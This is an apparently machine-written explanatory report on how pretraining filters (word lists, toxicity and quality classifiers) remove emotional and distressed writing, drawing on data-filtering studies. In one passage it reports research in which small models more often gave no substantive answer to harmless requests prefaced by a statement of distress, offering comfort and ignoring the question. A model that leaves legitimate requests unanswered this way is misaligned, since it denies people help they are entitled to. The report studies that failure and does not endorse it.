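# What a language model loses when negative emotion and distress are filtered out of its pretraining text

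## Toxic text, negative emotion and distress

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, and its behaviour depends heavily on the text its developers give it. Developers have long deleted some of that text before training, usually because it is toxic, which roughly means rude or abusive. A newer question is whether they should also delete hostile, grieving, frightened and despairing passages. The model might then write more calmly, but it might also understand less about people who are angry or in pain. Weighing that trade-off requires some terms from machine learning and psychology.

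### How developers make a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model practises predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly at each step to improve its predictions. The largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion further tokens, chosen more carefully, in "mid-training", which continues the same prediction task.

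Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. If someone gives it half of an angry letter, it will tend to write the other half. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards for good answers.

Pretraining takes much longer than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on post-training. A developer can therefore redo a post-training decision in days, but changing what was included in or left out of the pretraining text means repeating the longer stage.

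### Filtering, thresholds and ablations

Filtering deletes documents, or parts of them, from the training text when a word list or a classifier flags them. A word list is crude and takes little compute, since it flags any text containing a listed word. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits such tools, including a list of slurs and a list of sexual vocabulary that the makers of the widely used C4 web corpus applied. A classifier is a small trained model. People label example texts, the classifier learns which features go with which label, and it then scores any new text, usually between 0 and 1.

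The developer still has to choose a threshold. A toxicity filter deletes every document that scores above it, so lowering the threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. Quality filters instead keep the documents with high scores. The choice of threshold can change a corpus drastically. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens, filtering the same corpus again at a much higher quality threshold, and training for one trillion more tokens on what was left. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed writing, uses an extremely low quality threshold for its web text, intended to remove little besides noise.

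To find out what a filter does to a model, researchers run an ablation, in which they train otherwise matched models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text and compare them. The models are small because full-size runs cost too much. The Common Pile paper, for example, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Those datasets differ in many ways at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a filter.

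A comparison that needs less compute starts from a finished model. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, took GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and continued its pretraining on either non-toxic or toxic documents. They then gave the original and both new versions harmless sentence openings and generated 25 continuations of each. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was 48% for the original GPT-2, 23% after the non-toxic documents and 77% after the toxic ones. Because GPT-2's original pretraining had already included plenty of toxic text, the experiment doesn't show how a model trained without any would behave.

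### What "toxic" means

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service also scores text for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit language, among other attributes, but its published list has no score for sadness, fear or despair.

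*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The service's definition of toxicity will remain in use after that because other classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, including the toxicity classifier that ships with Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

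The definition depends on how a comment affects other people, and people differ in what affects them. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. The public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to the human labellers require only one of these two conditions. In principle, a post could therefore be labelled toxic just because it is so sad that people are likely to leave.

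Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability and count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, unlike any real corpus, and that researchers then picked cut-offs such as 0.7 ad hoc. Suppose a score of 0.7 does mean a 70% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic set, which is odds of 7 to 3. Now take a corpus where only 2% of documents are toxic, but where toxic and harmless documents otherwise resemble those in the set. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 7/3 × 2/98, so a document with this score has only about a 4.5% chance of being toxic, and a filter that deletes such documents deletes mostly harmless ones.

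The service also scores text without accounting for who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It uses only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its documentation omits. This hardly matters for a comment under a news story, but the service will score a memoir on its opening lines alone unless the developer submits it in pieces.

### Negative affect and distress

Psychologists use "affect" to cover both moods and emotions. The best-known model of affect, from Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), places feelings around a circle. The horizontal axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant and the vertical axis from sleepy to highly activated. A feeling at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), with pleasure at 0° and pure activation at 90°. Distress, at 135°, is unpleasant and activated in equal measure (−0.71, 0.71). Depression, at 225°, is just as unpleasant but low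 in activation (−0.71, −0.71). When Russell asked 36 students to arrange eight feeling words around a circle, ten produced exactly the predicted order, and most of the others came close.

Negative affect here means the whole unpleasant half of the circle, from fear, anger and frustration at the top to misery, sadness and gloom lower down. One influential variant of the model uses the term only for the activated states. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, point out that this definition excludes sadness, and that over half of the sampled papers that relied on this variant showed signs of misreading the term.

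In this report, "distress" means any strong, unpleasant emotion that a writer or character is struggling to bear, whether or not they are agitated. Some researchers define it more narrowly, following Russell's circle. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how emotional wording changes a model's answers, defines distress as unpleasant and activated. That would leave out the flat, exhausted despair of many people in serious trouble.

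A text may also involve the emotions of several people, and a filter that gives each document a single score does not distinguish them. *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of English sentences with emotion ratings, separates the writer's feeling from the feeling a sentence produces in a reader. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of readers' responses to literature, cites work in which narration and dialogue follow different emotional courses within the same story. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) concludes that giving a whole text one emotion, without asking whose it is, simplifies what the text conveys.

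The main difference between toxicity and distress is that toxicity is something done to a reader or a target, whereas distress is a state someone is in. Russell's circle doesn't separate the two, because "angry" and "afraid" lie close together on it, and the angry person may be abusing the frightened one. Some psychologists add a third axis, dominance, which *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* describes as the feeling of control or power over a situation. This axis helps to separate rage from fear, but it still describes the person who has the feeling, not whether anyone else gets hurt.

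### Six hard cases

The table applies both definitions, read strictly, to texts that a filter might plausibly meet.

| Text | Toxic? | Distressed? |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide note without a rude word | No: it attacks nobody | Yes, the writer |
| A grieving memoir full of profanity | No, if the swearing has no target | Yes, the writer |
| A calm, polite racist essay | Yes: it demeans the people it describes | No |
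| A clinical description of panic | No | No: it describes the state from outside |
| A furious complaint to a company | Only if it insults or threatens someone | Angry, certainly; distressed if the writer is overwhelmed |
| A villain's speech in a novel | Yes towards the victim in the story, no towards the reader | Perhaps not the villain; probably the victim |

Real classifiers depart from the strict reading, most clearly on the memoir and the essay. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short test items for the Perspective API. Eighteen were harmless but contained swear words, such as an excited announcement of a new job, and the service rated all of them toxic. It gave lower scores to politely worded prejudice: 17.4% for a complaint about paying taxes to feed "lazy low-income families", and 35.8% for a sentence refusing people of the reader's race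 entry to a forum. Piedras and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and chose many of their items after checking the score, so their results show that these errors occur, but not how often. The errors are still a problem for emotional writing, because a classifier that responds to such surface features can rate a mourner who swears as more toxic than a polite racist.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on benchmarking language models, reports that the books in MassiveText, a large training corpus, had a higher average toxicity score than the corpus's news or Wikipedia text. According to the paper, toxicity scores from the Perspective API may also not be meaningful for writing that differs much from online comments in length, topic or style. A villain's speech in a novel may therefore score like an abusive online comment. If the filter removes the chapter, it also removes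 the victim's terror and the narrator's response to the scene.

Text "about" distress is hard to filter because "about" can mean either naming an emotion or expressing it. A filter based on a list of emotion terms would delete a textbook's clinical description that mentions panic in every line, even though nobody in it is panicking, and would keep a suicide note that never names a feeling.

### Four abilities and a tendency

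A model might also lose more than one ability through filtering. One is recognition, the ability to tell whether a text expresses a hostile or emotional state, and which one. For example, when someone writes that they have given the dog to their sister and paid back everyone they owed, the model recognizes possible suicidal despair even though the message contains no sad words.

Discussing an emotional state is different, because nobody in the conversation needs to be in it. For example, a student might ask why a panic attack can feel like a heart attack, and the model would explain.

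Responding means dealing well with a person who is feeling the emotion at the time. In an example from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a user writes that everything is terrible right now, and the model has to produce a reply that helps. Models can fail at this even when they have clearly recognized the emotion. Miao and colleagues took harmless requests and put a first-person statement of distress before each one. The share of requests that received no substantive answer rose from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B and from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. In their example, the model offered comfort and ignored the question.

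Steerability is how far developers can change a model's behaviour after pretraining without damaging its other abilities. For example, a company might want its support assistant to stop replying angrily to angry customers, but still need it to recognise their anger and sort out their refunds.

All four are things a model can do, or that developers can do with it. A model's tendency to write in a distressed voice is a habit that can vary independently of them. For example, when Anthropic researchers turned down an internal pattern associated with calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the model coding tasks with impossible requirements, its reasoning broke into outbursts in capital letters. Such text does not settle whether the model feels anything, and a model does not need the habit to have the abilities.

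Removing despairing and panicked writing before pretraining might weaken that habit, since Anthropic suggests that the make-up of the pretraining data shapes a model's emotional responses. The hope would be to do this while keeping the abilities. Researchers have trained models without toxic text and measured what changed, but nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on distress, and the evidence there is much thinner.

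## What existing filters remove from emotional writing

No developer appears to have published a pretraining filter aimed at sadness, fear or despair. Existing filters still remove emotional writing because it shares vocabulary, style or subject matter with text that developers want to delete. The amount removed depends heavily on the kind of filter, and filters meant to improve a corpus's quality rather than its safety remove the most.

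### Filters in current use

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers dealt with harmful text. Some used word lists or similar rules (C4, Falcon, Gemma), some used toxicity classifiers (Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning, OLMo), and some used quality filters (GPT-3, Gopher). The survey found no mention of a harm filter for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers of those models may not have used one or may not have disclosed it, and Stranisci and Hardmeier see a general trend towards disclosing less.

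Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, gives one of the fuller recent accounts of filtering. Reflection started with about 101 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, rules about surface features such as document length left 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion, or about 14% of the deduplicated text. To choose the rules, Reflection had a judge model score sample documents from 0 to 4 and then searched for rules that raised the average score, so both the rules and the classifier select for quality as judged by a model. The report covers safety filtering in one paragraph. Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and plans to add more specific filters for individual harms.

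### Word lists and sexual-content filters

The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, most of them sexual. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same list to sentences that mention named people in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin. The five most common matches were "dick" (also a man's name), "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". It is hard to write about sexual abuse, or about how depression affects a marriage, without using the word "sex".

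A filter that deletes a whole page over one listed word removes more text than one that deletes only the matching sentences. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others. A page of n sentences is then kept with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten sentences and 36% for fifty. Real matches cluster on the same pages, so the actual loss is smaller, but a long personal narrative is still more likely to be deleted than a short post.

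A second list, of slurs, removed less than 1% of the mentions. Its most common matches included "married to", a phrase that appears in many obituaries.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit, recounts that Dodge and colleagues documented C4 in 2021 and found that word lists of this kind suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. The audit itself found similar patterns. Among Common Crawl sentences flagged by at least one of its four filters, the sexual word list matched 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Nobody appears to have checked whether distressed writing follows the same pattern. If it does, a model would lose more of it when it concerns women or transgender people.

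Some developers also block web addresses, as the makers of Falcon's corpus did. This method ignores wording, so it would keep a survivor's essay on a newspaper's site, but it would remove all of a support forum that was blocked by mistake.

### Toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers delete much less. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Perspective API with a cut-off of 0.8 removed just over 0.1% of mentions, and the classifier that ships with Dolma removed 0.3% to 0.9%. The tools also flag different sentences. Profanity-check, which the makers of the Pile corpus used, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Whether a furious letter to a hospital stays in a corpus may therefore depend on which tool the developer chose.

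Piedras and colleagues found that the Perspective API rated harmless swearing as toxic, and such swearing appears to be the API's main source of false alarms. Kumar and colleagues looked at comments that the API had rated as toxic but their human raters had not. Profanity accounted for 82% of these and negative sentiment for only 6%. Accounts of grief written without profanity should therefore mostly pass.

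Filters also make errors with dialect. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that common methods for making models less toxic made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) found that such methods reduced models' coverage of text about marginalised groups and of those groups' dialects. A classifier that misclassifies a dialect as abuse will also remove grief and fear written in that dialect.

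Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that a filter that sorts text into toxic and safe may flag a medical article on preventing suicide because it contains the term "self-harm". They add a middle class, "topical", for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it. They used a GPT-4 model to sort three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and the large filtered web corpus FineWeb.

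| Pages on self-inflicted harm | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

FineWeb had more than twice Common Crawl's share of pages on self-inflicted harm, so ordinary cleaning did not remove the subject. Mendu and colleagues attribute the larger topical shares to the cleaned corpora's higher proportion of news, health and similar pages.

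Their scheme still has no obvious category for people writing about their own despair. Its examples of topical pages are recovery programmes, clinical guidelines and rehabilitation resources. Its examples of toxic pages are romanticised suicide methods, communities that promote anorexia, and instructions for substance abuse. A post by someone who wants to die fits neither description. It may be labelled toxic, because extreme dieting and suicidal ideation made up 91% of the toxic cases in this category. The labels are also unreliable. When Mendu and colleagues checked them against expert judgements, the test set contained just 12 toxic self-harm pages. The reported precision and recall imply that ten of these were found and seven other pages were wrongly flagged.

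### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles text that the developer considers good. Older classifiers compare pages with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Many newer ones predict how a large language model would rate a page's educational value.

These filters remove the most. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two of the older type. The one that used Wikipedia as its standard removed 11% to 17% of mentions, and the one that used Reddit's links removed 33% to 45%. Neither was very good at removing abuse. Over 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged passed the Wikipedia filter, and 69.3% passed the Reddit filter. The two kinds of filter can even have opposite effects on the same text, since books tend to score as both toxic and high in quality.

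Style alone can determine whether a page passes a quality filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores rose more on two similar classifiers. With a typical threshold of 3, each of the three classifiers admitted roughly 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages even though the originals had scored 2 or less.

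Scores rose on average in all 26 subject areas, though the experiment did not single out emotional pages. Rewriting of this kind would turn a first-person account of panic into a description of panic, and the classifiers would presumably score the description higher too. Classifier-based quality filtering is widespread. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz name Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used it.

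Whether such a filter drops personal narrative and conversation depends on which classifier the developer picks. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. They then used each of two popular classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, to select the highest-scoring tokens, about 29 billion in each case. DCLM's classifier gives high scores to text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each category's share of the text before and after selection.

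| Category | Whole corpus | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Professional nonfiction, including memoirs and obituaries | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Social life, in any format | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Health, in any format | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

These shares understate the loss, since both selections discard about 85% of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept roughly 4% of the text on social life, 8% of comments and forums, 10% of personal blogs and 32% of the text on health. A model trained on that selection would probably get proportionally more of its text about depression from clinics and less from people who have it. The classifier would keep a comparatively large share of polished memoirs. DCLM's classifier kept about 22% of comments and forums, perhaps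 because its reference collection is conversational.

The shortage of conversation makes the trained model worse at predicting conversational text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 23.8 on Reddit text, and one trained on the educational selection had 29.9. On scientific papers, the educational model did better, with 10.2 compared to 12.2 for the FineWeb model. Reddit covers far more than people's troubles, so this is evidence about informal conversation in general.

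*AboutMe* (2024) examined how filters treat websites whose creators describe themselves. The quality filters it tested generally favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations. This was partly because many low-scoring pages belonged to online shops and other businesses, but nearly all the filters still removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages on the same topic. Quality filters therefore do not penalise writing simply for being personal. They are more likely to remove writing that is informal, conversational or unlike an article, and much distressed writing is all three.

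Developers can train a classifier to avoid some of these mistakes. Reflection tested its own on a small set of deliberately difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52 at separating good pages from bad, DCLM's scored 0.65 and Reflection's scored 0.91. Stricter filtering can also make a model worse by developers' own standards. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering could lower a model's performance on a wide range of tasks, and suggests that the filter had been optimised too hard for a measure that only approximates quality.

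### Whether people agree with the filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit, is the most direct test of whether filters delete the right things. It applied four filters to sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. Two were the lists of sexual words and slurs, and the other two were Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from banned Reddit communities. The audit also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a deployed chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. 72,659 sentences were flagged by at least one filter.

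Two linguistics students then judged whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and could note what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but two people who both usually vote to keep will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

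κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. The students agreed beyond chance a little under half as much as they could have, and another pair might therefore have produced a figure noticeably different from 88.5%. The auditors also deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so 88.5% is not an error rate for filtering in general.

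A bigger limitation for emotional writing is that the audit sampled sentences that mention gender or regional origin and did not sample for emotion. Its closest evidence is the students' reasons for keeping a sentence. They cited first-person testimony 16 times, compared with 76 times for practical information and 54 for political viewpoints. Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged one of the practical sentences, which describes scraping the skin off a wart to look for blood clots. A classifier that makes this mistake might also flag a plain description of an injury in an account of self-harm.

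### Direct measurements on distressed text

Nobody appears to have published the share of posts about depression, self-harm, abuse or grief that each standard pretraining filter removes, though a few studies have measured something similar.

*HEAL-Summ*, a system for summarising health information, checks its summaries with a toxicity model that gives scores from 0 to 1. Summaries about suicide, sexual exploitation and medical assistance in dying scored highest, but none scored above 0.01. The paper suggests that emotional tone or traumatic subject matter may explain these slightly higher scores. Any ordinary filtering threshold would keep all of these summaries. But they are calm, machine-written texts for the public, so the result may not extend to a post that someone writes in despair.

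*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) is about people whose abusers use technology against them. The researchers removed emojis from 10,845 English comments in Reddit threads where such people had asked for help, then ran the comments through the Perspective API and counted scores above 0.5 as positive. They caution that the scores do not show whether a thread was supportive overall. The comments are replies, so the scores also do not show how the API would rate the victims' own accounts.

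On this indirect evidence, current toxicity filters probably remove little quietly sad writing. Quality filters probably remove far more of it because they delete much more text of every kind.

### What a distress filter would do

A developer who wanted to remove distress on purpose would need a new classifier, and even a good one would have the same base-rate problem as a toxicity score. Suppose 2% of the documents in a corpus of one million express distress, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

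| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed documents | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Other documents | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| All documents | 47,400 | 952,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter wrongly removes only 3% of the documents that express no distress, but these are 49 times as common as the documents it targets, so they make up 62% of what it removes. The documents removed by mistake would tend to resemble distressed writing, so they might well include advice columns, clinical pages, letters of condolence and novels. A model could have learned from these how people describe distress and respond to it.

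The filter also misses 2,000 distressed documents. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, would begin with 15 billion documents, and at the same rates 30 million distressed ones would remain after filtering. The model would still read about despair, but probably in an unrepresentative selection, because documents with obvious emotional vocabulary are easier to catch.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of the distressed documents and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The filter then misses only 200 distressed documents, but it also deletes 98,000 others.

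Real classifiers may do worse than the invented one. Mendu and colleagues tested the Perspective API on 491 web pages labelled by experts, splitting each page into pieces of 500 characters. It caught 51% of the toxic pages. Of the pages it flagged, 80% were toxic, but toxic pages made up as much as a third of the test set, compared with 2% to 4% of the web corpora in the same paper. At those lower rates, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong, unless it made fewer mistakes on ordinary pages than on the difficult ones in the test. Deleting single passages or tokens instead of whole documents would spare more of the surrounding text, but the same arithmetic would apply to each passage.

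## Recognising hostility after toxic text has been removed

A model that has read little abuse might write less of it but also be worse at recognising it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues first tested this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023; published at NAACL in 2024). They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the training text. Their work remains the main evidence on whether filtering harms recognition.

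### How the experiment worked

Longpre and colleagues used two English corpora, C4 and the Pile. They used a version of C4 without the obscenity-list filter that its makers had originally applied. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, court filings and computer code. Its makers had already left out some sources as too toxic or explicit, so even the "unfiltered" Pile is not a raw sample of the internet.

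They scored the documents with the Perspective API and made five filtered versions of each corpus, deleting documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They made another version by applying the obscenity list. For C4, they also used an inverse filter that deleted the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. They then pretrained a separate model on each version.

To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets, training it a little further on labelled examples of one task each time. Social Bias Frames has labels for whether a text is offensive, including through implied stereotypes. DynaHate contains hate speech collected over several rounds to be hard for classifiers, and the tests use rounds 3 and 4. ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups. All three datasets concern insult and prejudice, and none has labels for whether a writer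 is angry, frightened or sad.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(the model gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one)

Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on where anyone sets the cut-off between toxic and harmless.

They tested toxic writing without fine-tuning, using Gehman and colleagues' measure, which is the share of sentence openings that lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. They calculated this separately for toxic and harmless openings. A third test measured the average share of toxic continuations for openings that mention gender, race or religion. The Perspective API scored all the continuations. Its scores had also determined which documents were deleted, so any abuse it misses could have stayed in the corpus and gone uncounted in the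 test.

### Recognition and toxic writing under each filter

Longpre and colleagues report two summary scores for each model, one for recognition and one for toxic writing. Each score is the average percentage change from the unfiltered model across the relevant tests. For example, with the strictest filter on the Pile, the four recognition tests changed by −2.5%, −1.0%, −3.8% and −3.3%, an average of −2.7%.

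| Documents deleted | Pile: text kept | Pile: recognition | Pile: toxic writing | C4: text kept | C4: recognition | C4: toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 99.1% | −0.5% | −1.9% | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 97.4% | −0.9% | −9.2% | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 90.8% | −1.0% | −18.1% | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 80.7% | −1.6% | −26.7% | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
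| Score above 0.3 | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the obscenity list | 70.7% | −1.6% | −28.0% | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | – | – | – | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Recognition got worse with every stricter threshold, but toxic writing fell much further. At the strictest setting, which deleted about 40% of each corpus, the percentage drop in toxic writing was at least ten times the drop in recognition. Most of the deleted text can't have been abusive in any ordinary sense, so the models probably also lost a lot of heated, crude or borderline writing.

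Filtering with the obscenity list reduced the model's ability to recognise hostility as much as filtering with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5. On C4, the list reduced the model's toxic writing less than the classifier did. On the Pile, the two reduced it by similar amounts, but the list removed ten percentage points more of the text.

The separate recognition tests moved by very different amounts. This table compares the unfiltered models with the most heavily filtered ones, in AUC.

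| Test | Pile: unfiltered | Pile: above 0.3 deleted | C4: unfiltered | C4: above 0.3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 90.7 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| ToxiGen | 90.8 | 89.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 82.1 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.1 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 75.6 |

Results on ToxiGen hardly changed. But on DynaHate's fourth round, the C4 model's chance of ranking a hateful text below a harmless one rose by more than half, from 15.8% to 24.4%, which is enough for a moderation team to notice.

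Most of the large loss on C4 comes from DynaHate. Without DynaHate's two rounds, the summary score for the strictest C4 filter would be about −1.5% instead of −5.2%. The scores for both rounds seem to come from the same fine-tuned model, so one unlucky fine-tuning run could have lowered both.

The inverse filter improved recognition without adding any toxic text. Deleting 7.8% of C4 increases each remaining document's share by only about 8%, so a fairly small change in the mixture went with 15.6% more toxic writing by the model. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to developers who need a model for moderation. They argue that pretraining should aim at good recognition, since later training can curb toxic writing.

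A quality filter worked about as well. It favoured pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and its strictest version kept only 45.6% of C4. The resulting model scored 1.8% better than the unfiltered one at recognising hostility, and its toxic writing rose by 9.6%. This may be because the filter raised the share of toxic text, since the most toxic documents in these corpora had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. Quality filters can remove much informal writing, but this result suggests they don't necessarily make a model worse at recognising hostility.

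### Which sources teach recognition

Longpre and colleagues also removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, pretrained a model on the rest and repeated the tests.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9% | −1.9% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical articles | 14.9% | −0.2% |
| Other academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0% |
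| Legal texts | 9.0% | −0.4% |
| Web pages that Reddit users linked to | 6.9% | −1.5% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% |
| "Social" sources | 1.2% | +0.1% |

Removing books or linked web pages hurt recognition far more than removing the "social" sources. But the social group is much smaller, and its name is misleading. It consists of film and video subtitles, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, emails from the energy company Enron, proceedings of the European Parliament and posts from the technology site Hacker News. Hardly any of this resembles a quarrel between relatives or a support forum, so the result is weak evidence about the value of personal conversation.

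Removing books, the source with the highest toxicity scores, reduced a model's ability to recognise toxicity slightly more than removing the 9.2% of the Pile that scored above 0.7 for toxicity. A novel often shows an insult alongside the speaker's motive and the target's reaction, which might help a model learn what makes the words hostile. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

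### Losses on question answering

Toxicity filtering also affected tasks unrelated to abuse. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the C4 models on one question-answering dataset and then tested them on a wider collection. Compared with the unfiltered model, the average score changed by +0.2, −0.7, −1.2, −2.0 and −2.7 points as the threshold fell from 0.95 to 0.3. At 0.3, the strictest setting, scores fell by 4.4 points on questions based on web text but only 0.3 on academic questions. The figures differ slightly in the paper's 2024 version, which lists the 2.7-point loss at the 0.5 threshold.

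The "common sense" group of questions comes closest to testing emotional understanding because it includes SocialIQA, a set of questions about why people act as they do and how they are likely to feel afterwards. The group's average rose by 1.7 and 2.9 points under the two mildest filters and fell by 0.9, 0.3 and 1.3 under the other three. The paper gives no separate SocialIQA score, so gains on questions about physical objects or general knowledge could have offset a loss there.

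Changes of this size in the common-sense group probably mean very little. In the Pile experiments, the group's score fell whichever source was removed. It dropped by 3.5 points without the social sources and by 5.8 without code and mathematics. It seems more likely that the unfiltered Pile model happened to do well on these questions than that removing code hurt the model's reasoning.

### How much of the recognition loss to believe

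Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once because pretraining is expensive. They also couldn't release the models or code, which makes their results harder to check.

The paper's tables give some indication of how much scores vary by chance. The quality-filter results include a second set of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ from the first by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on DynaHate's third round. Small changes on a single test are therefore weak evidence. But these two differences go in opposite directions, and the second set's summary score, measured against the first, would be only −0.2%, so the averages seem to be steadier than the individual tests.

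The consistent order of the results is stronger evidence. If the threshold made no difference, the five filtered models for a corpus would be equally likely to come out in any of 120 orders, so the chance of recognition falling at every step would be 1 in 120. It fell at every step in both corpora, which would have a 1 in 14,400 chance of happening. The downward trend is therefore very unlikely to be noise, though any single figure might be.

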